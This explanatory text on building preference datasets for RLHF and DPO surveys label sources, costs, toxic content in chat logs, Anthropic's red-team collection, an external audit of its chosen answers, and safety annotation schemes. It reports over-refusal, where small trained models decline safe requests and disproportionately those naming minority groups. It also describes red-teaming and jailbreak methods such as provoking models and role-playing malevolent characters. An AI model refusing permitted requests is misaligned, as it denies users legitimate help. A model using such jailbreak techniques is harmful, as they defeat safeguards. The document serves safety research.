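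They also checked what the models had learned. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, pick the three most prominent differences between the answers in each of 200 training pairs from a list that included correctness, tone and humour. It did the same for 200 pairs that each contained one answer written before training and one written after. In the case they examined most closely, Llama 2 trained on its own answers, the differences were distributed similarly in both sets, and those that were more common in the training pairs were also more common as changes in the model. This held for irrelevant features such as tone as well as for relevant ones such as helpfulness. The evidence comes from DPO on models with at most 7 billion parameters, and it relies on a single AI model to identify the differences.

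Two side experiments by Huang and Goyal show what can go wrong when answers are labelled by their source. In one, they always labelled Gemma 2's answer as chosen and Mistral's as rejected, since Gemma 2 is the stronger model. Llama 2 began to use more emojis, bold text and bullet points, which were all more common in the Gemma answers, and its win rate without the length correction fell from 10.4% to 9.0%. A reward model rated Mistral's answer higher in roughly 30% of the same pairs, and with those labels the win rate rose to 11.5%. The other experiment used human solutions to school mathematics problems as the chosen answers and Llama 2's own as the rejected ones. The model learned to write more digits, often in meaningless calculations, and its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%.

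Labelling by source can still work. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model from the open Tülu 3 project on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer was always labelled better than a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's. Across 11 benchmarks, the result matched that of the Tülu project, which had used answers from far larger models and had GPT-4o score them at a cost of about $10,000. Two models from one family probably write in a similar style, so their answers differ mainly in quality, whereas Gemma's and Mistral's also differ in formatting. Neither study tests this explanation. Geng and colleagues' result also shows that pairs can be useful without being on-policy, and even when both answers are worse than the trained model could write.

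### Choices, scales and ties

The simplest way to record a judgment is to have the annotator click on the better answer. Many annotation tools also let annotators rate how much better it is. Anthropic's crowdworkers used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. An even number of points rules out the tie that a five-point scale allows at its midpoint. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons at the weakest level of preference and treated all the others as equal.

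For HelpSteer3, three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues averaged the three closest scores and rounded the result. They discarded the pair if those three scores were more than two points apart. For example, if five annotators give 2, 2, 3, −1 and −3, the negative scores are excluded and the pair gets a 2. If three annotators give 1, 1 and −1, the average rounds to 0 and the pair is a tie.

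Wang and colleagues published the ties but left them out of reward model training. A tie suggests that the differences between two answers matter little, but the standard pairwise loss can only use pairs in which one answer is preferred.

People also use scales differently. Annotators from the company Scale AI, who judged the English and programming tasks, mostly gave scores near 2 or −2. Those from Translated, who judged the other languages, gave more scores near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may train their staff differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar answers. In either case, a 2 from one workforce may not mean the same thing as a 2 from the other.

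### Turning ratings and rankings into pairs

An annotator or a model can also rate each answer separately, for example from 1 to 5, and the developer can then make pairs from the ratings. UltraFeedback and datasets derived from it pair the highest-rated answer with a randomly selected lower-rated one. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains a research agent with DPO, pairs each of the two best attempts at a task with each of the two worst. Of these pairs, up to four in total, it keeps only those in which the chosen attempt has a higher score. If the attempts score 5, 5, 5 and 2, two of the four pairs are kept.

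Ranking gets more comparisons out of each reading. InstructGPT's annotators saw between four and nine answers at a time and put them in order. A ranking of K answers contains

K × (K − 1) / 2

pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. With about 33,000 prompts, the whole training set would contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs if there were no ties.

These pairs are not independent, because ranking A above B and B above C already implies a preference for A over C. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. One pass was enough because each answer could contribute to up to eight separate updates of the model's parameters.

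Ouyang and colleagues solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch, the group of examples that a model processes before it adjusts its parameters. The model scores each of the nine answers once, computes the loss for all 36 pairs from those scores and makes one combined adjustment. Processing the pairs separately would mean scoring answers 72 times. They also divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, so a prompt with nine answers didn't count six times as much as a prompt with four. The reward model stopped overfitting and predicted unseen comparisons much better.

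### What a binary label leaves out

Most training reduces preference records to a winner and a loser. According to *MixDPO* (2026), standard methods treat every label as equally certain, whatever the prompt or annotator. If everyone slightly prefers one answer, the labels are the same as if everyone strongly preferred it, so the reward model learns the same score gap in both cases.

There are two common ways to restore preference strength to the loss. One is to multiply the loss by the strength, so that a pair marked "much better" counts three times as much as one marked "slightly better". For a "much better" pair with a score gap of 1, the loss would rise from 0.31 to 0.94. The other is to subtract a margin from the gap before calculating the loss, which trains the model to separate the answers further when the preference is stronger. The default version in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins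 for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) increases the margin in equal steps with the recorded strength.

The evidence for a benefit is mixed. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by the strength because an earlier comparison had found that this worked better than either a margin or the ordinary loss. *ResponseRank* (2025) used annotators' stated strength in a different method and reports a gain of 0.6 percentage points on RewardBench, too small to distinguish from chance. The study suggests that people report strength unreliably and that most of its labels fell into one category. It also tested annotators' response times, on the theory that people decide faster when a preference is strong, but this worked poorly. The annotators also answered other questions for each pair, which may have hidden any such pattern.

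Another option is to compare the preferences themselves. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 to judge which of two labelled pairs has the clearer winner. One example in the model's instructions is a request for a poem about dogs, where the chosen answer is about a dog and the rejected one describes a cat.

### Conversations with several turns

In a conversation, the prompt for each new answer includes everything before it. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between two answers at every turn and continued from the one they picked, which yielded about four comparisons per conversation. Lambert describes this as unrolling one conversation into several training prompts and warns that it can bias the data if done carelessly. Long conversations contribute more pairs than short ones, and their later pairs share most of their text. The data also contains no user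 replies to the rejected answers.

HelpSteer3's annotators judged only the last answer in each conversation. This avoids the repetition but gives no direct judgment of the earlier turns.

It is also unclear who should judge the answers. The person who wrote the prompts knows best what they meant, but may favour answers that agree with them. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with asking whether someone else should label the answers for this reason. Using a separate labeller is hard in a live conversation, because the next message depends on which answer was chosen.

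### Labels without hired annotators

Forum votes can replace paid labels, as in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 sections of Reddit, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. Scores alone are misleading because earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so the dataset includes a pair only if the comment with the higher score was written later. For example, if a comment posted at noon has 40 points and one posted at nine that morning has 25, the noon comment becomes the chosen answer. If the scores are reversed, the pair is left out because the earlier comment's lead may come only from its extra three hours.

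The rule removes one source of error but leaves others. Scores are public, and a high score attracts more votes. The Stanford researchers also caution that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that popular posts could dominate the data. A post with 50 comments, the most they collected from any post, could in principle supply 1,225 pairs. They recommend limiting the number of pairs taken from each post and consider training only on pairs in which one comment has at least twice the other's score.

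Chatbot users provide labels too. Some products occasionally have users choose the better of two answers, which produces an ordinary preference pair. A thumbs up or down rates only one answer, so it doesn't fit the pairwise loss without a second answer to the same prompt. Methods such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization can train on single ratings directly. Both kinds of feedback record what people liked, so training on them can reward the wrong qualities.

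When a program can check answers, it can also label them. A developer can pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, or a text that meets a length limit with one that exceeds it. These labels are consistent and cheap to produce, but they cover only what the program tests.

AI feedback extends automatic labelling to requests with no checkable answer. A language model reads the prompt and the answers, then picks a winner or rates each one. GPT-4 did this for UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's labels were better than those of loosely supervised crowdworkers, but point out that it agreed with RewardBench's labels only 86% of the time, which limits the quality of any dataset it labels. They add that it tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. They also had a practical reason to use people, since OpenAI's terms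 can restrict commercial use of data labelled by GPT-4.

### What the same money buys

AI feedback is much cheaper than human labelling, so comparing equal numbers of pairs is little help in deciding which to buy. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two at equal spending. They estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, based on what crowdworkers earned for an earlier Anthropic dataset. Their synthetic pairs cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summarisation. For $100, a developer could buy 76 human-labelled pairs or about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

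For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote both sides of a conversation and two final answers. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the two answers 32 times in random order, and the majority vote decided the label. The 32 votes accounted for more than 98% of the cost.

Banerjee and colleagues tuned three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to imitate the chosen answers, then applied DPO to the pairs instead of training reward models. They used LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. They spent between $100 and $1,000 on each source, plus $13,000 on human data. An AI judge then compared the helpfulness models' answers with the chosen answers to 2,048 prompts from Anthropic's test set.

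Synthetic data matched or outperformed the other source at every budget where Banerjee and colleagues tested both. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, after which the results levelled off or fell. They suspect that further data from a single small generator and a single judge added little new information.

HelpSteer3 showed the opposite pattern. Models trained on up to $1,000 of its data barely improved on the untrained models, probably because that sum bought at most 769 pairs. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 pairs, it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the steady improvement to the use of answers from AI assistants, which annotators compared under explicit guidelines.

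Stanford Human Preferences did worse than no training at all. Models trained on it fell below the untrained baseline in all three families, and extra spending didn't help. Banerjee and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- Reddit scores reflect visibility, humour and community norms as well as helpfulness.
- The answers are forum comments, so the models learned to write like forum users, which the judge did not reward.
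- The trained models' answers varied unusually in length, which suggests that the data gave them no consistent style to learn.

They had already limited the data to four question-and-answer forums, kept only pairs with a large difference in score and taken one pair per post. Since this did not close the gap, they conclude that the votes are probably the cause. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the votes from the effect of the writing style. The first stage of training taught the models to imitate the chosen comments, which could lower the models' results even if every label were right. A reward model only learns to score answers, so it would avoid that problem, though it would still learn from the votes.

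Human data did less well on summarisation, where it stayed below the best synthetic result even at $13,000. Combining human and synthetic data didn't help on either task. With Llama, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of summarisation comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

The price of $1.30 per pair is too low for specialist work, where $13,000 would buy far fewer than 10,000 pairs. Banerjee and colleagues reached the same conclusions with prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but they applied one price to every human dataset. HelpSteer3 used at least three annotators per pair and required professional experience for its programming tasks. The engineers who compare code for Anthropic reported earning $280 per task, more than 200 times the price in the study.

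## Offensive and dangerous material in the training pairs

Public preference datasets contain racist remarks, sexual material and advice on committing crimes, sometimes in answers marked as chosen. Developers add some of this material on purpose by provoking a model into giving harmful answers, so that annotators can rate them poorly and a reward model can learn to give them low scores. The rest comes from chat logs and forum posts, which include whatever users asked a chatbot or were allowed to post.

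When developers collect harmful answers deliberately, they usually ask annotators to judge harm. Labels on material from a log or a forum more often record qualities such as helpfulness or popularity, so they may mark the harmful answer as the better one.

### Why developers include harmful answers

If no training pair contains a burglary plan, the reward model has to score any the policy generates without a label showing that people reject such plans. Developers therefore use red-teaming, deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output so that they can find or correct the fault. The adversarial requests from WildGuardMix in the Skywork collection serve the same purpose.

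Training on helpfulness labels alone doesn't reliably teach a reward model to prefer harmless answers. Bai and colleagues trained some reward models mainly on comparisons of helpfulness and tested them on comparisons of harm. The models did much worse than chance, so they must have tended to prefer the more harmful answer. This makes sense, because a more helpful reply to someone planning a robbery would give them a better plan. Reward models trained mainly on harm did just as badly on helpfulness. Training on a mixture of the two largely solved the problem, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions.

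The result also shows why stray harmful requests matter in a dataset labelled for helpfulness. An annotator who follows the instructions carefully may choose the more harmful answer.

### What arrives with chat logs

WildChat, the log of chatbot conversations that supplied most of HelpSteer3's general prompts, contains many toxic messages. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two automatic classifiers, Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation tool, on the log. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of the users' messages and 6.58% of the chatbot's replies as toxic. The chatbot was free and required no account, which may have attracted users whose requests other services refused.

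Most of the messages counted as "toxic" here are sexual. Of the user messages that the Moderation tool flagged, 88.51% fell into its sexual category. The figures are therefore a poor measure of dangerous technical requests, which can be politely worded.

The two classifiers often disagreed. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages and the Moderation tool 6.05%, but only 3.73% triggered both. Zhao and colleagues read examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. A developer who filtered WildChat with the Moderation tool alone would have missed about 42% of the messages that at least one tool flagged. Even the two tools together probably miss some toxic messages. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which introduced the log of a chatbot comparison site, reports many potentially harmful conversations that the Moderation tool had not flagged, and uses 110 such messages to test other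 moderation systems.

The rate depends heavily on where the conversations come from. Zhao and colleagues applied the Moderation tool to five other datasets. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) later applied it to 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude that people had shared through public links.

| Dataset | Source of the prompts | User messages flagged | Replies flagged |
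|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a comparison site | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| ShareChat | Public links to conversations | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced writers | 0.53% | 0.45% |
| ShareGPT | Conversations shared by ChatGPT users | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| Alpaca | A language model | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Dolly | Expert writers | 0.00% | 0.04% |

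The LMSYS figures come from a sample of only 1,000 examples, and OpenAI has changed the Moderation tool over time, so small differences between rows may not mean much. But the tool clearly flags almost nothing in prompts written for a dataset and a good deal in prompts from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. InstructGPT's annotators likewise found sensitive content far more often in customers' prompts than in contractors'.

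A few users can supply much of the material. Zhao and colleagues searched WildChat for seven well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. Users had copied them from the internet and submitted them almost 10,000 times. One jailbreak for erotic writing appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. The classifiers flagged 62% of the chatbot's replies to it, and success rates across the seven jailbreaks ranged from 16% to 71%. Limiting the number of prompts per user, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, would remove many of these repeats.

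The toxicity of replies also depends on the chatbot's age. In April and May 2023, chatbot replies in WildChat were toxic more often than user messages were. The share of toxic replies fell sharply after June, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's 27 June model update. Developers who reuse old replies as conversation history or as answers to compare are therefore using text produced under weaker safeguards.

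Yan and colleagues found that toxic user messages and toxic replies tended to occur in the same conversations on all five services, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Removing conversations with offensive user messages should therefore remove some offensive replies, but it would also remove examples of a chatbot responding well to abuse, which a safety dataset needs.

### How Anthropic collected its red-team comparisons

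Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) is the best-known collection of deliberately provoked answers. It has two parts, which Bai and colleagues kept separate. For the helpfulness part, crowdworkers asked a model for help or advice and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. For the harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer. Anthropic then reversed these choices for training, so that the reward model learned to score the less harmful answer higher.

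For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) instructed crowdworkers to provoke bad behaviour from the model and get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Before each attack, workers briefly described their plan in writing. They then talked to the model, usually for one to four turns, and rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers discouraged obvious profanity and suggested some example topics, but workers could choose their own and avoid subjects that upset them.

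Neither team defined harm for the crowdworkers. Ganguli and colleagues considered harm too complex and subjective to define, and let each worker decide which of two answers was worse. Bai and colleagues expected varied examples from many people to be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

Showing two answers at each turn gave the workers twice as many chances to catch the model misbehaving. The conversation continued from the worse answer, so they could push the model into increasingly bad behavior. This suited Anthropic's research on attacks but made the data less suitable for training. By the third turn, the prompt contained two answers that a worker had picked for being harmful. Apart from first turns, the pairs therefore mostly show how an assistant might respond after it has already misbehaved.

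Bai and colleagues acknowledged this problem when they released their results. They thought the design was "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior" and had made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have workers choose the better answer instead.

The red-team collection also contained few answers from Anthropic's improved models.

| How Anthropic produced the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
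|---|---|---|
| Lightly adapted language model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best drafts, selected by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

The answers in the helpfulness comparisons improved as the project went on, but about 95% of the red-team comparisons used answers from the earliest model. When neither of that model's two answers was good, the worker could only compare bad ones.

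Anthropic also released 38,961 complete red-team conversations with the workers' ratings. These transcripts come from the same project as the preference pairs but are a separate set, and include attacks on models of several sizes. The workers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. When reviewers sorted a sample by topic, the most common categories were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying.

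### An audit of the chosen answers

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues at McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, audited the preference pairs. As far as they know, this was the first external audit of a preference dataset. By then, more than 1,000 papers had cited the paper that introduced the pairs, and developers had trained more than 200 models on them.

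The auditors read 400 conversations from the harmlessness part and developed three categories for the chosen answers. They then sorted a random 10% of about 42,000 conversations by hand.

| Category | Share | What the chosen answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful and offers advice |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Misunderstands, repeats the request, asks for more information or produces nonsense |
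| Harmful | 43.7% | Complies with the harmful request, or expresses a harmful opinion about a minority |

In one pair, a user posing as a detective asks for help framing a homeless man for murder. The chosen answer expresses some doubt and then suggests framing a different homeless person. The rejected answer proposes another false accusation against the first man. The label is a reasonable judgment of which answer is worse, but neither answer is harmless. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice".

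With a sample of 4,200, chance could shift these shares by only about 1.5 percentage points. The auditors' judgment is a bigger source of uncertainty. They did all the sorting themselves, and initially only one auditor read each conversation. A second reading of 400 conversations hardly changed the overall shares, but the two readings matched only moderately on individual cases. Their kappa score, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, one reader considered a lukewarm answer about the Black Lives Matter movement harmful and another found it acceptable.

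The categories also have no obvious place for a plain answer to a harmless question, though the dataset contains such questions. The auditors used a clustering algorithm to group the crowdworkers' prompts into ten topics. Nine covered kinds of misbehaviour, such as theft, violence and invasion of privacy. The auditors labelled the tenth "irrelevant" because its prompts, such as one asking whether time flows only forward, would not provoke a harmful answer.

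They also trained a classifier on their labels and ran it over the whole harmlessness part, with similar results. This adds little independent support, because the classifier learned from those labels. It was right about 80% of the time on harmful and unhelpful answers but only 52% of the time on acceptable ones.

The two parts of the dataset also differ in which groups of people they mention. Chehbouni and colleagues searched the prompts for 50 identity terms (words for religions, ethnic groups, ages and other social categories). "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness part, and "old", "young" and "American" in the helpfulness part. Crowdworkers trying to get offensive answers often asked about minorities, while people who wanted advice on cooking or holidays had little reason to. A model trained on both parts may learn to treat the mention of a religion as a sign that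 a request is dangerous.

### Why the chosen answers are unsafe to imitate

Anthropic published the red-team transcripts with a datasheet that describes how the data were made and what they are suitable for. In it, Ganguli and colleagues caution that the data "may be upsetting or offensive" and list topics such as abuse, violence and self-harm. They add that the data "could also be used to train models that produce more harmful responses". They advise against that use and recommend the transcripts only for research and for building classifiers that detect harm.

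A less obvious risk in the preference pairs is that the word "chosen" makes harmful answers look like good examples. If the auditors' sample is representative, about 18,500 chosen answers in the training set are harmful, or roughly 12% of all chosen answers, including those in the helpfulness part. Training a model to imitate every chosen answer would teach it to give harmful answers to harmful requests.

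A reward model uses the same pairs differently, because its scores are only relative. As in Geng and colleagues' experiment with section headings, imitation moves a model towards the chosen answer, while preference training moves it in the direction from the worse answer to the better one.

A reward model learns from the differences between two answers, but the label doesn't show which difference decided the annotator's choice. If an annotator prefers a confused reply to a racist one, the model can learn that racism is bad, that confusion is good, or a mixture of the two. Confusion and harmlessness occur together often enough for a model to mistake one for the other, since 44.5% of the chosen answers were classed as unhelpful.

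DPO usually starts with imitation. Rafailov and colleagues tuned models on the chosen answers before applying the DPO loss, so that the starting policy would resemble the source of the data, and Chehbouni and colleagues did the same. A model trained only through this first step would have learned from the harmful answers and not yet learned to prefer anything else to them.

### What small models learned from the dataset

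To test how the data affect behaviour, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on three versions of the dataset. The first contained only the 118,263 helpfulness pairs. The second was the full training set of 160,800 pairs. For the third, they removed every pair whose prompt contained one of the 50 identity terms, which left 154,076. They chose old models because newer ones had already been through safety training that would obscure the effect of the data.

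They tested the models on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts contain words that might lead a model to mistake them for unsafe ones, such as "terminating" in a question about a contract. Each model answered every prompt 25 times.

| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
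| | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The models learned almost nothing about refusing from the helpfulness data. Adding the harmlessness pairs raised refusals of unsafe prompts to between 44% and 63%, but it also caused over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. All of the models still refused unsafe prompts far more often than safe ones, so they could distinguish the two to some extent.

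Many of these "refusals" were probably failures to understand the question. The auditors detected refusals by searching for key phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they counted apologies for not understanding and missed real refusals that were worded differently. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its answers, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. The Pythia model trained on the full dataset answered a question about how to end a contract with an apology and a statement that it did not understand. Chehbouni and colleagues think the models probably learned this from the confused answers among the chosen ones. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing those answers and retraining.

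In a second test, the auditors compared refusal rates across groups. They inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe prompts and 25 unsafe prompts about discrimination from XSTest, producing 2,500 prompts. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts naming African Americans, 88% of those naming Hispanic people, 30% of those using "young" and 20% of those using "older". All the groups appeared in the same 25 templates, so the rest of the wording can't explain the differences.

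The 92% figure applies to a narrow kind of question. The safe prompts in this test ask about nonsensical discrimination against a real group, so they resemble offensive questions but are harmless. A model might refuse ordinary questions about African American history or culture much less often. The test also can't show how much of the difference comes from the preference data and how much from associations GPT-2 had already learned from web text.

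For almost every group, removing the pairs with identity terms lowered the refusal rate for safe prompts that named the group. This suggests that the pairs strengthened the association, though they made up only 4% of the dataset.

On the general test, filtering had mixed results. GPT-2's refusal rate fell by 11 percentage points on safe prompts, but also by 12 points on unsafe ones. OPT's fell by 5 points on safe prompts and 3 points on unsafe ones, a small net improvement. Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts and slightly fewer unsafe ones. The auditors had not intended the filtered version as an improved dataset, and the results show that it would be a poor one, because deleting every prompt that mentions Muslims also removes the attacks on Muslims that a model needs to learn to reject.

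In a separate test of toxic language, each model continued sentences from the web 25 times each, and the auditors recorded how often at least one continuation was toxic. For sentences that were already toxic, the rate for GPT-2 was 54% after helpfulness training, 16% after training on the full dataset and 24% after training on the filtered one. The full dataset also reduced the rate in the other two models, from 65% to 44% and from 60% to 49%. The harmlessness pairs therefore reduced harmful output, even though many of their chosen answers were themselves harmful.

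All of this evidence comes from small models that Chehbouni and colleagues trained with DPO, without a reward model. Anthropic's models, by contrast, had up to 52 billion parameters, and its reward model scored new answers from the policy, including answers better than any in the red-team data. Bai and colleagues found that small reward models handled the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data less well than large ones. A larger model given the same training may therefore over-refuse less often than the models in the audit.

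### The dispute over leaving harm undefined

The strongest evidence for Anthropic's choices is that the data worked for their original purpose. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers judged models trained on both parts of the dataset to be very helpful, and much less harmful than models trained on helpfulness data alone. Ganguli and colleagues found that larger models trained this way were also harder to attack. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the harm scores came from the same kind of reward model that the models had been trained to score well on, and the attackers' own ratings showed no clear improvement with size.

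Relative judgments are also practical because a crowdworker can say which of two bad answers is worse without deciding where acceptable behaviour begins. If both answers help with a crime, the comparison still contains information that would be lost if workers were told to select only good answers. The workers never certified the chosen answers as harmless, so the auditors' figure of 43.7% is not an error rate. It does show that the dataset contains few examples of good answers. A reward model can learn from this dataset that one kind of racist reply is worse than another and still have little basis for preferring a thoughtful refusal to a blank one. Other datasets add a separate label for whether each answer is safe.

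Chehbouni and colleagues also object to the lack of a definition of "harmful". Some workers took it to mean jokes about bodily functions, and others sexual violence. Training gives both kinds of pairs equal weight, and the dataset has no label for severity. The auditors argue that the dataset combines problems that need different solutions. Protecting personal data calls for different expertise from reducing prejudice, and mistakes have different consequences. A model that won't answer a question about "killing" a computer process only annoys the user, but one that won't discuss certain ethnic groups treats their members worse than other people.

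Ganguli and colleagues left the task open to get a wider variety of attacks, and this partly worked. They found clusters that a fixed list might have missed, including subtle attempts to elicit misinformation and questions about animal cruelty. Reviewers often chose "other" even with 20 topic labels to choose from. But about 50 of the 324 workers produced around 80% of the attacks, and some of them reused a template to ask for insults about one group after another. No one asked for malicious code, although the models could program. Anthropic's staff found that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked well, but the released data contain no successful attacks of this type. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining open-ended attacks with a list of harms to cover, which would partly meet the auditors' objection.

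A definition might not produce much more agreement. When three reviewers and the original attacker judged whether an attack had succeeded, their agreement (kappa) was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. The auditors used explicit written categories and still reached only 0.50. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but some of the disagreement seems to be about harm itself and would remain even with better instructions. With a definition, later users would still know what the labels mean.

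Later users often ignored these questions. The auditors surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the work of Bai and colleagues and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset to compare training algorithms or cited it as background. About half of the papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, generally presenting it as unavoidable. The audit suggests that the trade-off comes partly from the data, since a model that has learned to respond to difficult requests with confusion will be less helpful but no better at judging harm.

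### Releasing harmful examples

Before publishing the red-team transcripts, Ganguli and colleagues listed the arguments for and against. Researchers could use the data to build harm detectors, study how attacks work and automate them. Few groups could afford to collect anything similar, since the crowdworkers had cost at least $60,000 and the engineering and computing at least ten times as much. An earlier public dataset of attacks on chatbots had proved useful, but it contained only about 5,000 conversations.

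However, anyone could use the transcripts to train a harmful model. With preference pairs, they would only need to reverse the labels to reward the worse answer. The transcripts might also reveal weaknesses in deployed systems, upset readers or give Anthropic bad publicity. They also contained personal details, and 916 attacks in one cluster were attempts to extract addresses, identity numbers and similar information. Anthropic removed every conversation that matched a pattern search for such information. The model had made up the addresses that Anthropic checked, but Anthropic could not easily verify other details, such as social security numbers, and warned that some might remain.

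In June 2022, two months before the release, an independent researcher had already trained and deployed GPT-4chan, a language model built from posts on a forum notorious for racism. Ganguli and colleagues cite it as proof that one person can make a harmful model fairly easily from public data. The case supports both sides of the argument, because it shows that people will train such models but don't need a red-team dataset to do it.

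The argument is different for dangerous technical information, which is harder to find than offensive language. Some crowdworkers asked how to make bombs or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether those workers had the expertise to judge the answers. A worker might mark a useless recipe as highly harmful, or fail to notice that another would work. Many of the recipes were probably useless because the models of 2022 lacked the technical knowledge to produce better ones. A similar collection from a current model could contain working instructions, so the decision to publish in 2022 is a weak precedent for releasing one today.

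Ganguli and colleagues consulted academics and representatives of three other AI companies, who generally favoured publication. They concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, but regretted having to decide largely on their own and called for a neutral forum where developers could discuss such releases.

Once released, the examples spread into other datasets. BeaverTails, a collection of more than 300,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs, was built with Anthropic's red-team data. Its annotators compared answers and also judged each one for safety. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, the annotators considered 45% of the preferred answers harmful.

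## How comparisons about safety are designed

When both answers to a prompt are harmful, an ordinary ranking still makes one of them the chosen answer, and the reward model learns to score it higher. Such pairs are common even in carefully managed collections. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model of that name, reports that both answers were unsafe in 35% of the company's safety comparisons and both were safe in 47%. In only 18% was the chosen answer safe and the rejected one unsafe.

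Developers have responded by asking annotators whether each answer is safe at all, training a second reward model, constructing pairs with a known contrast, and writing rules for a language model to apply. Each method moves some of the judgment about harm from annotators to the dataset's designers.

### Separate labels for safety and helpfulness

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators first mark each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The annotators then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

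One example is a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised reply ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness. The safety labels mark only the refusal as acceptable. With a single overall ranking, each annotator would have to decide privately how much weight to give helpfulness and harmlessness.

Annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave a single overall preference. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% on overall preference. When researchers checked a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

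The same group at Peking University later produced a larger dataset of this kind. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected 265,000 question-and-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts, each with a safety label, and 166,800 preference pairs. The labels cover 19 categories of harm, including insults, cybercrime, human trafficking and animal abuse, and three levels of severity:

- **Minor:** a short-term effect on individuals, who recover without outside help.
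- **Moderate:** usually illegal, with serious harm to individuals or limited harm to groups, and in need of government or professional intervention.
- **Severe:** widespread and lasting harm, often to whole groups, that takes national or international resources to repair.

Severity labels partly address the objection that Anthropic's red-team data gives a crude joke the same weight as a violent crime, but they are hard to predict. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on the severity-labeled dataset separated safe from unsafe answers with 93% accuracy, but correctly identified only 47% of the minor harms and 64% of the severe ones. The categories also overlap, and annotators sometimes disagreed about which applied.

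### A cost model with a boundary at zero

Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They used the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels to train a second network, the cost model, which gives each answer a cost C that should be higher for more harmful answers. Its loss for one pair is

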